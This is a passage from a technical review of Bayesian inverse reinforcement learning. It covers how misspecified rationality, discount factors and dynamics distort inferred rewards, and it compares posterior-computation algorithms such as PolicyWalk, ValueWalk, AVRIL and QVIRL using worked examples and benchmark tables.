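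In the mud example the goal's reward is fixed at 10, so the learner can adjust only m. Suppose the walker has m = −3 and β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. After many walks at the fork with three dry tiles, the learner estimates m at −4.29, because it attributes the walker's consistency to a stronger dislike of mud. At the fork with seven dry tiles it then takes the dry route, worth 4.78, although the muddy route is really worth 6. A designer who fixes some rewards to make the others identifiable therefore loses the protection against a wrong β.

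### Small differences in behaviour

The 2023 paper treats two rewards as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on the 0 to 1 scale described earlier. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

They prove that a Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to come within ε of the true reward if and only if the expert acts as a Boltzmann expert would with some reward within ε of the true one. The expert's mistakes therefore do little harm if a slightly different reward would explain them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a similar condition and proves that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert itself, apart from the usual estimation error.

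A learner can infer the wrong reward even when the expert's action probabilities are close to those the model predicts. If one of two routes is better by 0.01, a Boltzmann walker with β = 1 takes it 50.25% of the time. A real walker who takes it 49.75% of the time behaves almost identically, yet the learner will infer that the other route is better. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and soft-maximum models. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

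In the example, the learner loses only 0.01 by taking the wrong route, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The distance is still at its maximum of 1 because it measures how differently two rewards rank policies, regardless of how much the learner loses.

### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a walker with m = −2 has a discount factor of 0.8, while the learner assumes 0.9. At the original fork, with β = 1, the walker compares

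Short route: −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6

Long route: 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12

The walker values the short route 0.88 more than the long one, so it takes the long one only 29% of the time. The learner calculates that the short route is worth m + 9 and the long one 7.29. To explain the same frequency, it needs m + 9 − 7.29 = 0.88, so it infers that m = −0.83, mistaking the walker's impatience for a tolerance of mud.

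This error can lead to a bad choice elsewhere. Suppose two routes of equal length differ only in that one crosses mud and the other crosses nettles, which have a known reward of −1.5. The learner will choose the mud, though the walker would prefer the nettles. Correcting the discount factor at this stage wouldn't help, because the delays are the same on both routes.

If the walker's discount factor is 0.89 instead, the learner estimates m at −1.86, an error of only 0.14. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected slightly wrong discount factors to be mostly harmless in general. Their 2024 paper proves that, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the inferred reward can be at least about 0.5 from the true reward, provided that the expert's actions affect where it goes. This holds for the optimality, Boltzmann and soft-maximum models, whichever discount factor one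 uses to compare the rewards.

The proof relies on potential shaping, so a tiny change in the discount factor causes a reversal only if the shaping is enormous, as with the ridge that had a potential of −1,000. The mud example avoids this problem because only one reward is unknown, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate give a more extreme case in which only one transition has any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

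For a Bayesian learner, the size of the error therefore depends on how much probability the prior gives to heavily shaped rewards. But the expert's discount factor may be far from the assumed value. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and that much behavioural research supports hyperbolic discounting. A single γ cannot describe hyperbolic discounting, because the discount per step is steep at first and then becomes gentler.

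### False beliefs about the dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the dynamics. If the learner's transition probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state, however slightly, the inferred reward can again be about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where a step lands straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. Suppose one expert gets a reward of 1 for every move to the right, whether straight or diagonal. A second gets −1 for moving straight to the right and 2 for moving diagonally to the right. For both, moves to the left have the opposite rewards. Trying to go right earns each expert 1 on average, so they behave identically. On firm ground, though, the first should go right and the second left. A learner that doesn't know the grid is slippery will conclude that both like moving straight to the right.

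The expert may instead be wrong about the dynamics. Suppose a walker doesn't mind mud (m = 0) but believes there is a 50% chance that the short route is blocked just after the mud, in which case the walk ends without a reward. The short route is worth 4.5 to this walker, who takes the long one 94% of the time. A learner that knows the route is always open will infer m = −4.5. No number of walks at this fork can distinguish a walker with m = 0 and this false belief from a well-informed walker with m = −4.5.

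*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) therefore treats three things as unknown: the reward, the dynamics that the expert believes in and the real dynamics. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward and the expert's beliefs into a single posterior. The likelihood is still a product over the demonstrated choices, but the learner calculates the Q-values from the believed dynamics. The prior is proportional to

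exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)),

where P̂ stands for the believed dynamics and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The number λ expresses how accurate the designer thinks the expert's beliefs are. For example, suppose the recordings include three passages through the mud, none of them blocked. With λ = 1, a belief in a 50% chance of blockage gets one eighth of the prior weight of a belief that the route is always open. With λ = 0.1 it gets 81%, and the learner will readily explain avoidance of mud by a false belief.

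Wei and colleagues compute the most probable combination of reward and beliefs, not the whole posterior. They tested the method on a five-by-five grid where the expert walked from one corner to the opposite corner. With λ = 0.001, the learner gave high rewards to cells far from the goal, and the beliefs it learned included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid didn't allow. With λ = 0.5 or 10, it gave high rewards only to cells near the goal, and the beliefs included fewer impossible moves.

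A large λ forces the believed dynamics to match the recordings but does not constrain them elsewhere. The fitting procedure then makes them predict bad outcomes for unrecorded actions, so the resulting policy is cautious about leaving the demonstrated states. On three simulated robots, with three sets of background data for each, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the other methods in six of the nine settings. These tests show that the method imitates well, but they do not show that it can detect false beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

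*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its model of the world, including its rewards. Several models can fit the same behaviour, so more data may not identify the agent's model. The paper works out which actions these models allow once the environment changes.

### Rewards that depend on history

A robot that has to be dry to recharge should go straight to the charger if it is dry, but find a towel first if it has stepped in water. If the state records only the robot's position, an expert will seem to choose different actions in the same state for no reason.

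*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a reward machine to represent rewards that depend on past events. A reward machine has a few internal states, such as "dry" and "wet", and changes state when the robot encounters labelled places such as water or a towel. The reward depends on the internal state and the label. The robot's position and the internal state together form the state of an ordinary MDP, so the learner can calculate Q-values as usual. For each demonstrated choice, the learner also needs the sequence of labels that the expert had encountered beforehand, to work out which internal state each candidate machine would have been in.

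It isn't clear what the average of two reward machines would mean, so the argument for planning on the posterior mean no longer applies. The learner instead searches for the most probable machine. The prior favours machines that rarely give rewards or change state.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grids. In the recharging task, the learner and the expert both scored 1.0. In a task of fetching coffee while avoiding decorations, the learner scored 0.68 and the expert 0.55. In a version with weak and strong coffee, the learner scored 2.0 and the expert 1.37. The learner did better in the two coffee tasks because its policy didn't include the expert's random errors. But the learner was given the number of internal states in the true machine, the possible reward values, and between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per task. It was also tested on the same grids the expert had used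 for the demonstrations.

Other models relax different assumptions in the table. Skalse and Abate describe work by Evans and colleagues on experts who discount roughly hyperbolically and by Singh and colleagues on experts who are sensitive to risk. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021) that is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. In that study, misspecified models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the models reduced the errors.

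### Separating reward from irrationality

The designers of these models decide in advance which kinds of error an expert can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both the reward and the expert's way of planning without assumptions about either.

They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A learner that knows the person's policy π can accept any pair for which p(R) = π. For a walker who always takes the dry lane, there are at least four:

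- The walker dislikes mud and chooses well.
- The walker loves mud and always picks the worst route by that standard.
- The walker wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The walker wants only to take whatever action the policy prescribes, and never looks beyond the next step.

Every reward function fits π, because for each one some planner produces π. Observing the walker in more environments helped when the learner knew how the expert planned, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner can prescribe any behaviour in each new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, for any policy the learner adopts, some possible reward function makes that policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

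Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any program for an acceptable pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then produce the walker who wants nothing, or the one who wants only to follow the policy, so both of these degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest acceptable pair. The mud lover is about as simple as the walker who dislikes mud, since their programs differ only by two minus signs.

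Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which behaviour is a bias and how strong the bias is. For example, one experiment found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating wants from errors.

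This part is a conjecture, and its argument has a gap. The reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. If people act by pursuing wants with imperfect planning, a program that works the same way might be the most compact description of what they do, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. However, a program can reproduce behaviour without marking anchoring on irrelevant digits as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference, so that information may have to be added.

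Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, simplicity gives it only a fragile advantage over its negation. With a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits would make the reasonable pair about 1,000 times more probable. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and a difference this small could disappear or reverse in another language. A simplicity prior has a similar problem in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. However, rival physical laws usually predict different results for some possible experiment, whereas the rival pairs make the same predictions about everything the person would ever do.

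### Assumptions from other sources

Bayesian IRL avoids the problem by assuming a planner. Boltzmann rationality with a positive β rules out both the mud lover who always picks the worst route and the walker who follows a fixed rule without wanting anything. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the justification for such an assumption must come from outside the demonstrations.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them will be enough to infer the rest from data.

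Another source of information is behaviour in tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on such tasks to predict the reward directly from behaviour. For example, a researcher could pay walkers to reach a hut and charge them for every muddy step. If the walkers mostly take profitable routes, they are evidently not minimising their reward, and their errors show how people plan. This still assumes that the walkers care about the money and would plan the same way for their own purposes. According to Skalse and Abate, an earlier attempt by Shah and colleagues (2019) to learn the planner from data met significant practical difficulties.

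### What imitation requires

Skalse and Abate aim mainly to find out what people really want. They note that imitation is less demanding, because a false reward is good enough if it helps the learner reproduce the behaviour.

How much less demanding imitation is depends on what the learner does with its estimate. If it uses both the planner and the reward to predict what the expert would do, every pair that produces the expert's policy serves equally well. The walker who dislikes mud and chooses well takes the lane, and so does the one who loves mud and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the policy is already known in every state, whereas an imitator has to predict it in unvisited ones. This is an ordinary prediction problem, where a preference for simple explanations can help, and the learner doesn't have to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

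The learner has to make this decision when it discards the expert's planner and optimises the reward itself. A learner that did this with the mud lover's reward would walk into the mud. Bayesian IRL normally optimises the inferred reward, so it treats the expert's departures from optimality as errors to remove. This is how Topper and colleagues' learner outperformed its expert. But if a walker sometimes takes a longer path for the view, and the reward function has no term for views, the learner will remove those detours too.

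## Algorithms for computing the posterior and their accuracy in simulation

A correct model of the expert is of little use if the learner can't compute the posterior. The mud example had only three candidate rewards, so a table was enough. But if each of 100 states can have one of ten rewards, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate reward functions, too many to list.

Scoring even one candidate reward function can be slow. The likelihood depends on the optimal Q-values, and to find them the learner must solve a planning problem by working out the best action in every state under that reward. This takes a fraction of a second for a small grid, but Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can take hours for tasks that need a neural network. Sampling methods have to repeat this planning step thousands of times.

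### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir introduced PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. An MCMC algorithm moves from one candidate reward function to another so that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the reward functions it passes through then approximates the posterior mean.

Suppose the learner has seen one long walk at the fork and considers only m = −2 and m = −5, with equal priors. From −2, the algorithm always accepts a proposed move to −5, because −5 has the higher posterior probability. From −5, it accepts a proposed move to −2 with probability 0.572/0.964, or 59%, and otherwise stays at −5. It therefore spends 37% of its time at −2 and 63% at −5, which are their posterior probabilities. The rule uses only the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so the algorithm never has to compute P(D), the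 denominator in Bayes' rule.

PolicyWalk moves between evenly spaced reward functions:

1. Choose a reward function at random and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward. With the policy fixed, this only requires solving linear equations.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, the policy is no longer optimal. Improve it by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's Q-values and switching to better actions.
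5. Accept or reject the new reward by the rule above and return to step 2.

The algorithm saves time because a small change in the reward usually does not change the optimal policy. At the fork, changing m from −3 to −2.9 requires no new planning. Changing it from −1.8 to −1.7 crosses the threshold at −1.71, so the algorithm needs a new policy, which it can find by changing a single action in the old one.

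Ramachandran and Amir proved that for N states the algorithm gets within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε). The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. They consider the limit on rewards harmless, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

However, the limit changes the posterior. With 1,000 states, rewards between −0.001 and 0.001, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02. Under the model, the probability that the expert takes the better of two actions is then at most about 50.5%, so each demonstrated choice gives almost no information. A larger β would restore the information, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with β. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PolicyWalk is fast in large environments where each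 choice is informative. The proof also leaves out the normalising sum in the likelihood, as mentioned earlier.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped shortly before reaching the optimum. The other maximised its reward over a limited number of future steps. PolicyWalk's mean reward was much closer to the true reward than the reward from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policy lost much less value. The method worked despite some false assumptions, since neither expert was Boltzmann-rational and the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, not the uniform prior the learner used.

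They also checked the posterior itself in an environment with 16 states. They found its samples very close to the rewards that had actually produced the same demonstrations, but they judged this from scatter plots of two states' rewards, without a numerical measure of accuracy.

### The most probable reward or the mean

Choi and Kim object to planning with the posterior mean. The mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, and it can itself be inconsistent with that behaviour. They prefer the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

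Their example is a row of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and γ is 0.9. The expert tries to move right in every state. The learner sees this behaviour and knows the three middle rewards, but must infer the two at the ends. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward stays at the left end, whereas the optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's.

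Trying to move right from the left end is optimal only if the reward there is less than about 26% of the reward at the right end. Choi and Kim used Gaussian priors centred on the true values, 0.1 and 1, but restricted both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. This restriction moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54 but leaves the modes at the true values, so the example favours the MAP estimate. Even with a uniform prior, however, the MAP policy matched the expert's, while the mean policy was wrong in two states.

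This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the mean policy has the lowest expected loss. The proof concerns loss averaged over the posterior, whereas Choi and Kim judge the policy by one true reward and by its agreement with the expert. When each choice has been demonstrated only once and the model allows for mistakes by the expert, the learned policy can reasonably differ from the demonstrations.

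Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the value lost compared with the expert, averaged over ten data sets:

| Number of unknown weights | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
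| 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The MAP estimate had a lower loss than the posterior mean in seven of the eight comparisons. This is surprising with the Gaussian prior, because no policy can have a lower average loss than the mean policy if the prior and the model of the expert are both right. But the model assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert, and the simulated expert was optimal. The sampling algorithm, which was much slower to converge, may also have returned an inaccurate mean, and with only ten data sets, the difference could be partly due to chance.

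In a simulated car race with 3,150 states, an expert who preferred to drive fast reached the goal in about 20 steps. The MAP policy took 25 steps and the mean policy took 33. Both methods overestimated the reward for driving fast, but the mean policy spent more time speeding around the track before it finished. With an expert who preferred to drive slowly, both methods succeeded.

Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by repeatedly changing the reward in the direction that increases the posterior probability most steeply. Their algorithm stores the conditions under which each policy it finds is optimal. If a new reward meets the conditions for a stored policy, the algorithm doesn't have to plan again, which made it 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. However, it may stop at a local maximum of the posterior, and it returns one reward function without the measure of uncertainty that a learner needs to act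 cautiously or to decide whether to ask the expert.

### ValueWalk

ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) proposes a set of optimal Q-values and calculates the rewards that would produce them, rather than the reverse. It then accepts or rejects both together. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, as explained earlier, so the algorithm needs no planning.

Suppose the algorithm proposes a Q-value of 6 for the short route at the fork. The next move, onto the goal, is worth 10, so the reward for mud must be 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3. The algorithm looks up the prior density of −3 and calculates the likelihood from the Q-values of the short route (6) and the long route (7.29), which give the long route a probability of 78%.

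With many unknowns, the calculation needs a correction. Let Q be the list of all Q-values, and let P̄ contain the probability of moving from each state-action pair to each other pair under the best policy for Q. Then

R = (I − γP̄)Q,

p(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) × det(I − γP̄),

where p_R is the prior density of the rewards. The determinant corrects for the way the conversion stretches or shrinks regions of the space of Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference in practice.

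ValueWalk also chooses its proposals more efficiently than PolicyWalk, which takes random steps. PolicyWalk rejects most steps if they are large, and small steps make successive samples nearly identical. ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to find candidates that are far away but still probable.

To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk these better proposals. They measured the seconds each method needed for one effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent draw from the posterior:

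| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with better proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, better proposals make PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and ValueWalk, which works with Q-values, is 24 times as fast as that improved version. On the grid with nine states, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two algorithms' posteriors, so ValueWalk's speed does not appear to reduce its accuracy.

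Parallel computing alone has achieved less. In Katupilla and Lakshminath's method for several experts, computing each likelihood still requires planning. Dividing the demonstrations among eight processors made the method 4.79 times as fast, but the score for sorting demonstrations by expert fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The errors in the reward weights hardly changed. Sorting got worse because each processor updated its own copy of the weights, and the program treated slightly different copies as different experts. Katupilla and Lakshminath expect that updating the weights on one processor would solve this problem.

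### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), replaces sampling with variational inference. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the algorithm uses ordinary neural-network training to search for the member closest to the posterior.

AVRIL trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, or for each state and action. The other outputs a single Q-value for each action. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training tries to maximise

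log P(a | s; Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term is larger when the Boltzmann formula gives the expert's action a higher probability, and maximising it alone would amount to behavioural cloning. The second term keeps q, the learned distribution of the reward, close to the prior p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The expression inside the last term is the reward implied by the two Q-values, and the term is large when that reward is probable under q. The number λ sets how strongly the two networks have to agree.

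AVRIL trains in minutes because it never solves a separate planning problem. But it ties its reward distribution to a single set of Q-values, while the true posterior contains many sets, each with its own rewards, so AVRIL's distribution is too narrow.

If both distributions are Gaussian and the implied reward equals the mean of q, the objective is highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ times the prior variance. The variance is therefore half that of the prior when λ = 0.5 and zero when λ = 1, whether the step appears in one demonstration or in a thousand. A real posterior should instead become narrower as evidence accumulates.

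Bajgar and colleagues demonstrated this sensitivity on a grid of nine states in their paper on QVIRL, a later method. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where accurate sampling gave 40 to 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. They note that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

The original version of AVRIL also trains only on the expert's own transitions. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the effect in a grid where an expert walks around an obstacle with a reward of −30 to reach a goal with a reward of 10. ValueWalk, which was given the dynamics, assigned almost all the probability to reward functions that rated the obstacle lower than the two tiles below it. AVRIL rated the obstacle no lower than most other states, because no demonstration entered it. A version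 of AVRIL that used the dynamics corrected this particular error.

Chan and van der Schaar present a similar pattern as an advantage. On their own test grid, the standard deviation of the reward was highest where the expert had rarely been, which they interpret as showing that the learner knows where it lacks data. High uncertainty is reasonable for a region the expert could not reach. But if the learner is just as uncertain about an obstacle right beside the expert's path, it is discarding evidence, since the expert could have entered the obstacle and chose not to.

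### QVIRL

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL) also uses a neural network, but it learns a distribution over Q-values, including their correlations, instead of a single set.

The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal only differences between Q-values in the same state. Suppose two actions have mean Q-values of 9 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.2 if the errors are independent, but only 0.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.98. In the second case, the learner can be confident about which action is better but uncertain how good either one is.

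To score a demonstrated action, QVIRL averages the Boltzmann probability over the possible Q-values. No exact formula exists for this average, so it uses an approximation. For two actions,

P(a) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²s²/π²))),

where Δ is the mean difference between their Q-values and s is its standard deviation. In the example, with β = 1, the better action has a probability of 87% with correlated errors and 69% with independent ones.

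The algorithm then calculates the distribution of the rewards, which depends on the value of the best action in the next state. It is uncertain which action is best, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL therefore uses a method that Clark published in 1961. It replaces the maximum of two action values with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance, then repeats this with that Gaussian and the next action's value until every action is included.

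Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions and keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. On a small grid, it compares the reward distribution with the prior at every state. In larger environments, it compares them on batches of recorded transitions, which can include trial runs by the learner as well as demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding such runs because the network learns a posterior only where it has data, and uncertainty estimates are most useful in states the expert didn't visit.

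### Likelihoods based on other data

Another way to avoid planning is to learn the likelihood from experts whose rewards are already known. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, take this approach, which they call kernel density Bayesian IRL. Their estimate has the form

P̂(s, a | R) = Σ wⱼ(R) K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ)).

The sum runs over steps recorded from the known experts. The function K is large when the recorded state and action are close to the ones in question. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for experts whose rewards are close to R. In effect, the algorithm estimates how often experts with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states.

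Mandyam and colleagues proved that if the known rewards cover the whole range of possible rewards, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one as both sets of data grow. In their smallest test, a grid with four states, the learner had only two known reward functions, neither close to the true one. Its posterior was still more concentrated around the true reward than PolicyWalk's or AVRIL's. They didn't check how often its intervals contained the true reward.

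The method becomes less accurate as the number of unknown rewards grows. With 25 states, it found the goal but gave some other states wrong rewards. Mandyam and colleagues therefore used features for larger problems. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a neural network compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, the method's loss was similar to or lower than AVRIL's, even when AVRIL's prior came from the known tasks.

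This likelihood also differs from the Boltzmann model in that it estimates the joint probability of a state and an action, rather than the probability of an action given the state. Experts with the same goals could therefore appear to have different ones if they start from different places.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which learns from people's preferences between demonstrations. To calculate how likely someone is to prefer one demonstration over another, it only has to add up the candidate rewards along each. This is fast enough that it could draw 200,000 reward samples for Atari games. In all five games tested, its policies scored higher on average than the best demonstration. The claim that QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels therefore applies only to learning from demonstrations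 without such preferences.

### Accuracy where the true reward is known

Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8×8 grids. For each grid, they gave the algorithms five demonstrations of five steps each from a Boltzmann expert with β = 2. They also supplied β, the dynamics and the Gaussian distribution from which the true rewards were drawn. Their version of AVRIL used the dynamics too, and they chose its λ on ten other grids to bring its posterior as close as possible to ValueWalk's.

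A 90% interval is a range that contains 90% of the posterior probability. If a method is well calibrated, about 90% of these intervals contain the true value.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% intervals containing the true reward | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| 90% intervals containing the expert's true action probability | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
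| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL's posterior is clearly overconfident, as the analysis of its objective suggests. QVIRL's calibration is almost the same as ValueWalk's. But calibration alone is a weak test here because the true rewards were drawn from the learner's prior. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have scored about 90% in the first row.

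The log density measures how much probability the posterior places close to the true reward. If the prior's standard deviation is 3, as the figures imply, the prior alone would average about −2.52. ValueWalk and QVIRL therefore improved on the prior only slightly, which makes sense because the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. AVRIL did much worse than the prior alone. For predicting actions, however, QVIRL was only a little closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL was.

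QVIRL's assumption that the posterior is Gaussian also limits its accuracy. On the grid with nine states, the true posteriors of several rewards had a longer tail at low values. QVIRL roughly matched their means and standard deviations but couldn't reproduce this skew. The error matters most to a cautious learner, because risk measures such as CVaR depend on that tail.

### Larger environments

The standard control problems have too many states to list, so ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a small neural network and samples the network's parameters. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander). ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, although both came close with 15. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took one to five minutes.

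The difference was largest when data were scarce. After one Lunar Lander demonstration, AVRIL's average log probability for the expert's actions in new recordings was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 20,000, even with only four actions to choose from. ValueWalk's predictions improved steadily and became more certain with more demonstrations, as expected of a Bayesian learner.

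QVIRL trained in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Besides Lunar Lander, Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a highway simulator in which a car changes lanes and speed in traffic. QVIRL reached roughly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single set of Q-values. Its results also varied less from run to run. With 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander or three in the highway simulator, all the methods performed at about the expert's level.

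For Atari, each learner received 20 demonstrations and had to work from the screen images:

| | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log probability of new expert actions, Pong | Log probability of new expert actions, Space Invaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
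| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

In Pong, QVIRL scored 0.6 higher than cloning, which is within the margin of error. In Space Invaders, QVIRL beat cloning by about 100 points. But IQ-Learn, which doesn't compute a posterior, scored slightly higher than QVIRL in both games. When demonstrations are plentiful and the learner plays the same game as the expert, a posterior over rewards adds little to the score.

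QVIRL predicted the expert's actions much better than the other methods did, but its probabilities may still have been poor. If the figures are averages per action, as in the paper's other tests, guessing uniformly among six possible actions would give −1.79 in either game. QVIRL would then have done worse than guessing, probably because it gave too little probability to actions the expert sometimes took. It could still have achieved high game scores, since these depend mainly on the learner's preferred action.

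The calibration results from small grids may therefore not carry over to large environments, where no accurate posterior is available for comparison. QVIRL's objective also changes in continuous environments, where the designer has to choose how much the prior counts relative to the demonstrations instead of leaving this to Bayes' rule, as on a small grid. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to this choice, but the width of its posterior could again depend partly on a setting rather than on the evidence.

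### Assuming the wrong β

These algorithms usually take β as given. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested wrong values of β with simulated Boltzmann experts and found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A high assumed β makes the learner confident in a small set of rewards. If the expert makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

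The mud example shows the same asymmetry. Suppose a rather careless walker has m = −5 and β = 0.5, and takes the long route eight times and the short one twice. With equal priors on 0, −2 and −5, the learner's conclusion depends on the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Posterior probability of the true value, −5 | Posterior probability of −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 78% | 19% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 81% | 19% |
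| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 99.9% |

Halving β only widens the posterior slightly. Doubling it makes two short walks so improbable for someone who hates mud that the learner infers the walker barely minds it.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on experts with four values of β, ranging from random to practically optimal, and trained a learner with each of the four values on each expert. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured the difference between the learner's and the expert's probabilities for the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner matched the expert most closely when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, slightly underestimating β also appeared safer than overestimating it. This measure reflects how well the learner predicts the expert, not how much reward its own policy would earn.

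## Simulated tests in states without demonstrations

An accurate posterior helps a learner only if the learner uses it to choose good actions in states without demonstrations. Simulations can measure this directly, because the researcher chose the true reward function and can calculate how much reward the learner's policy collects.

### One tile of unknown reward

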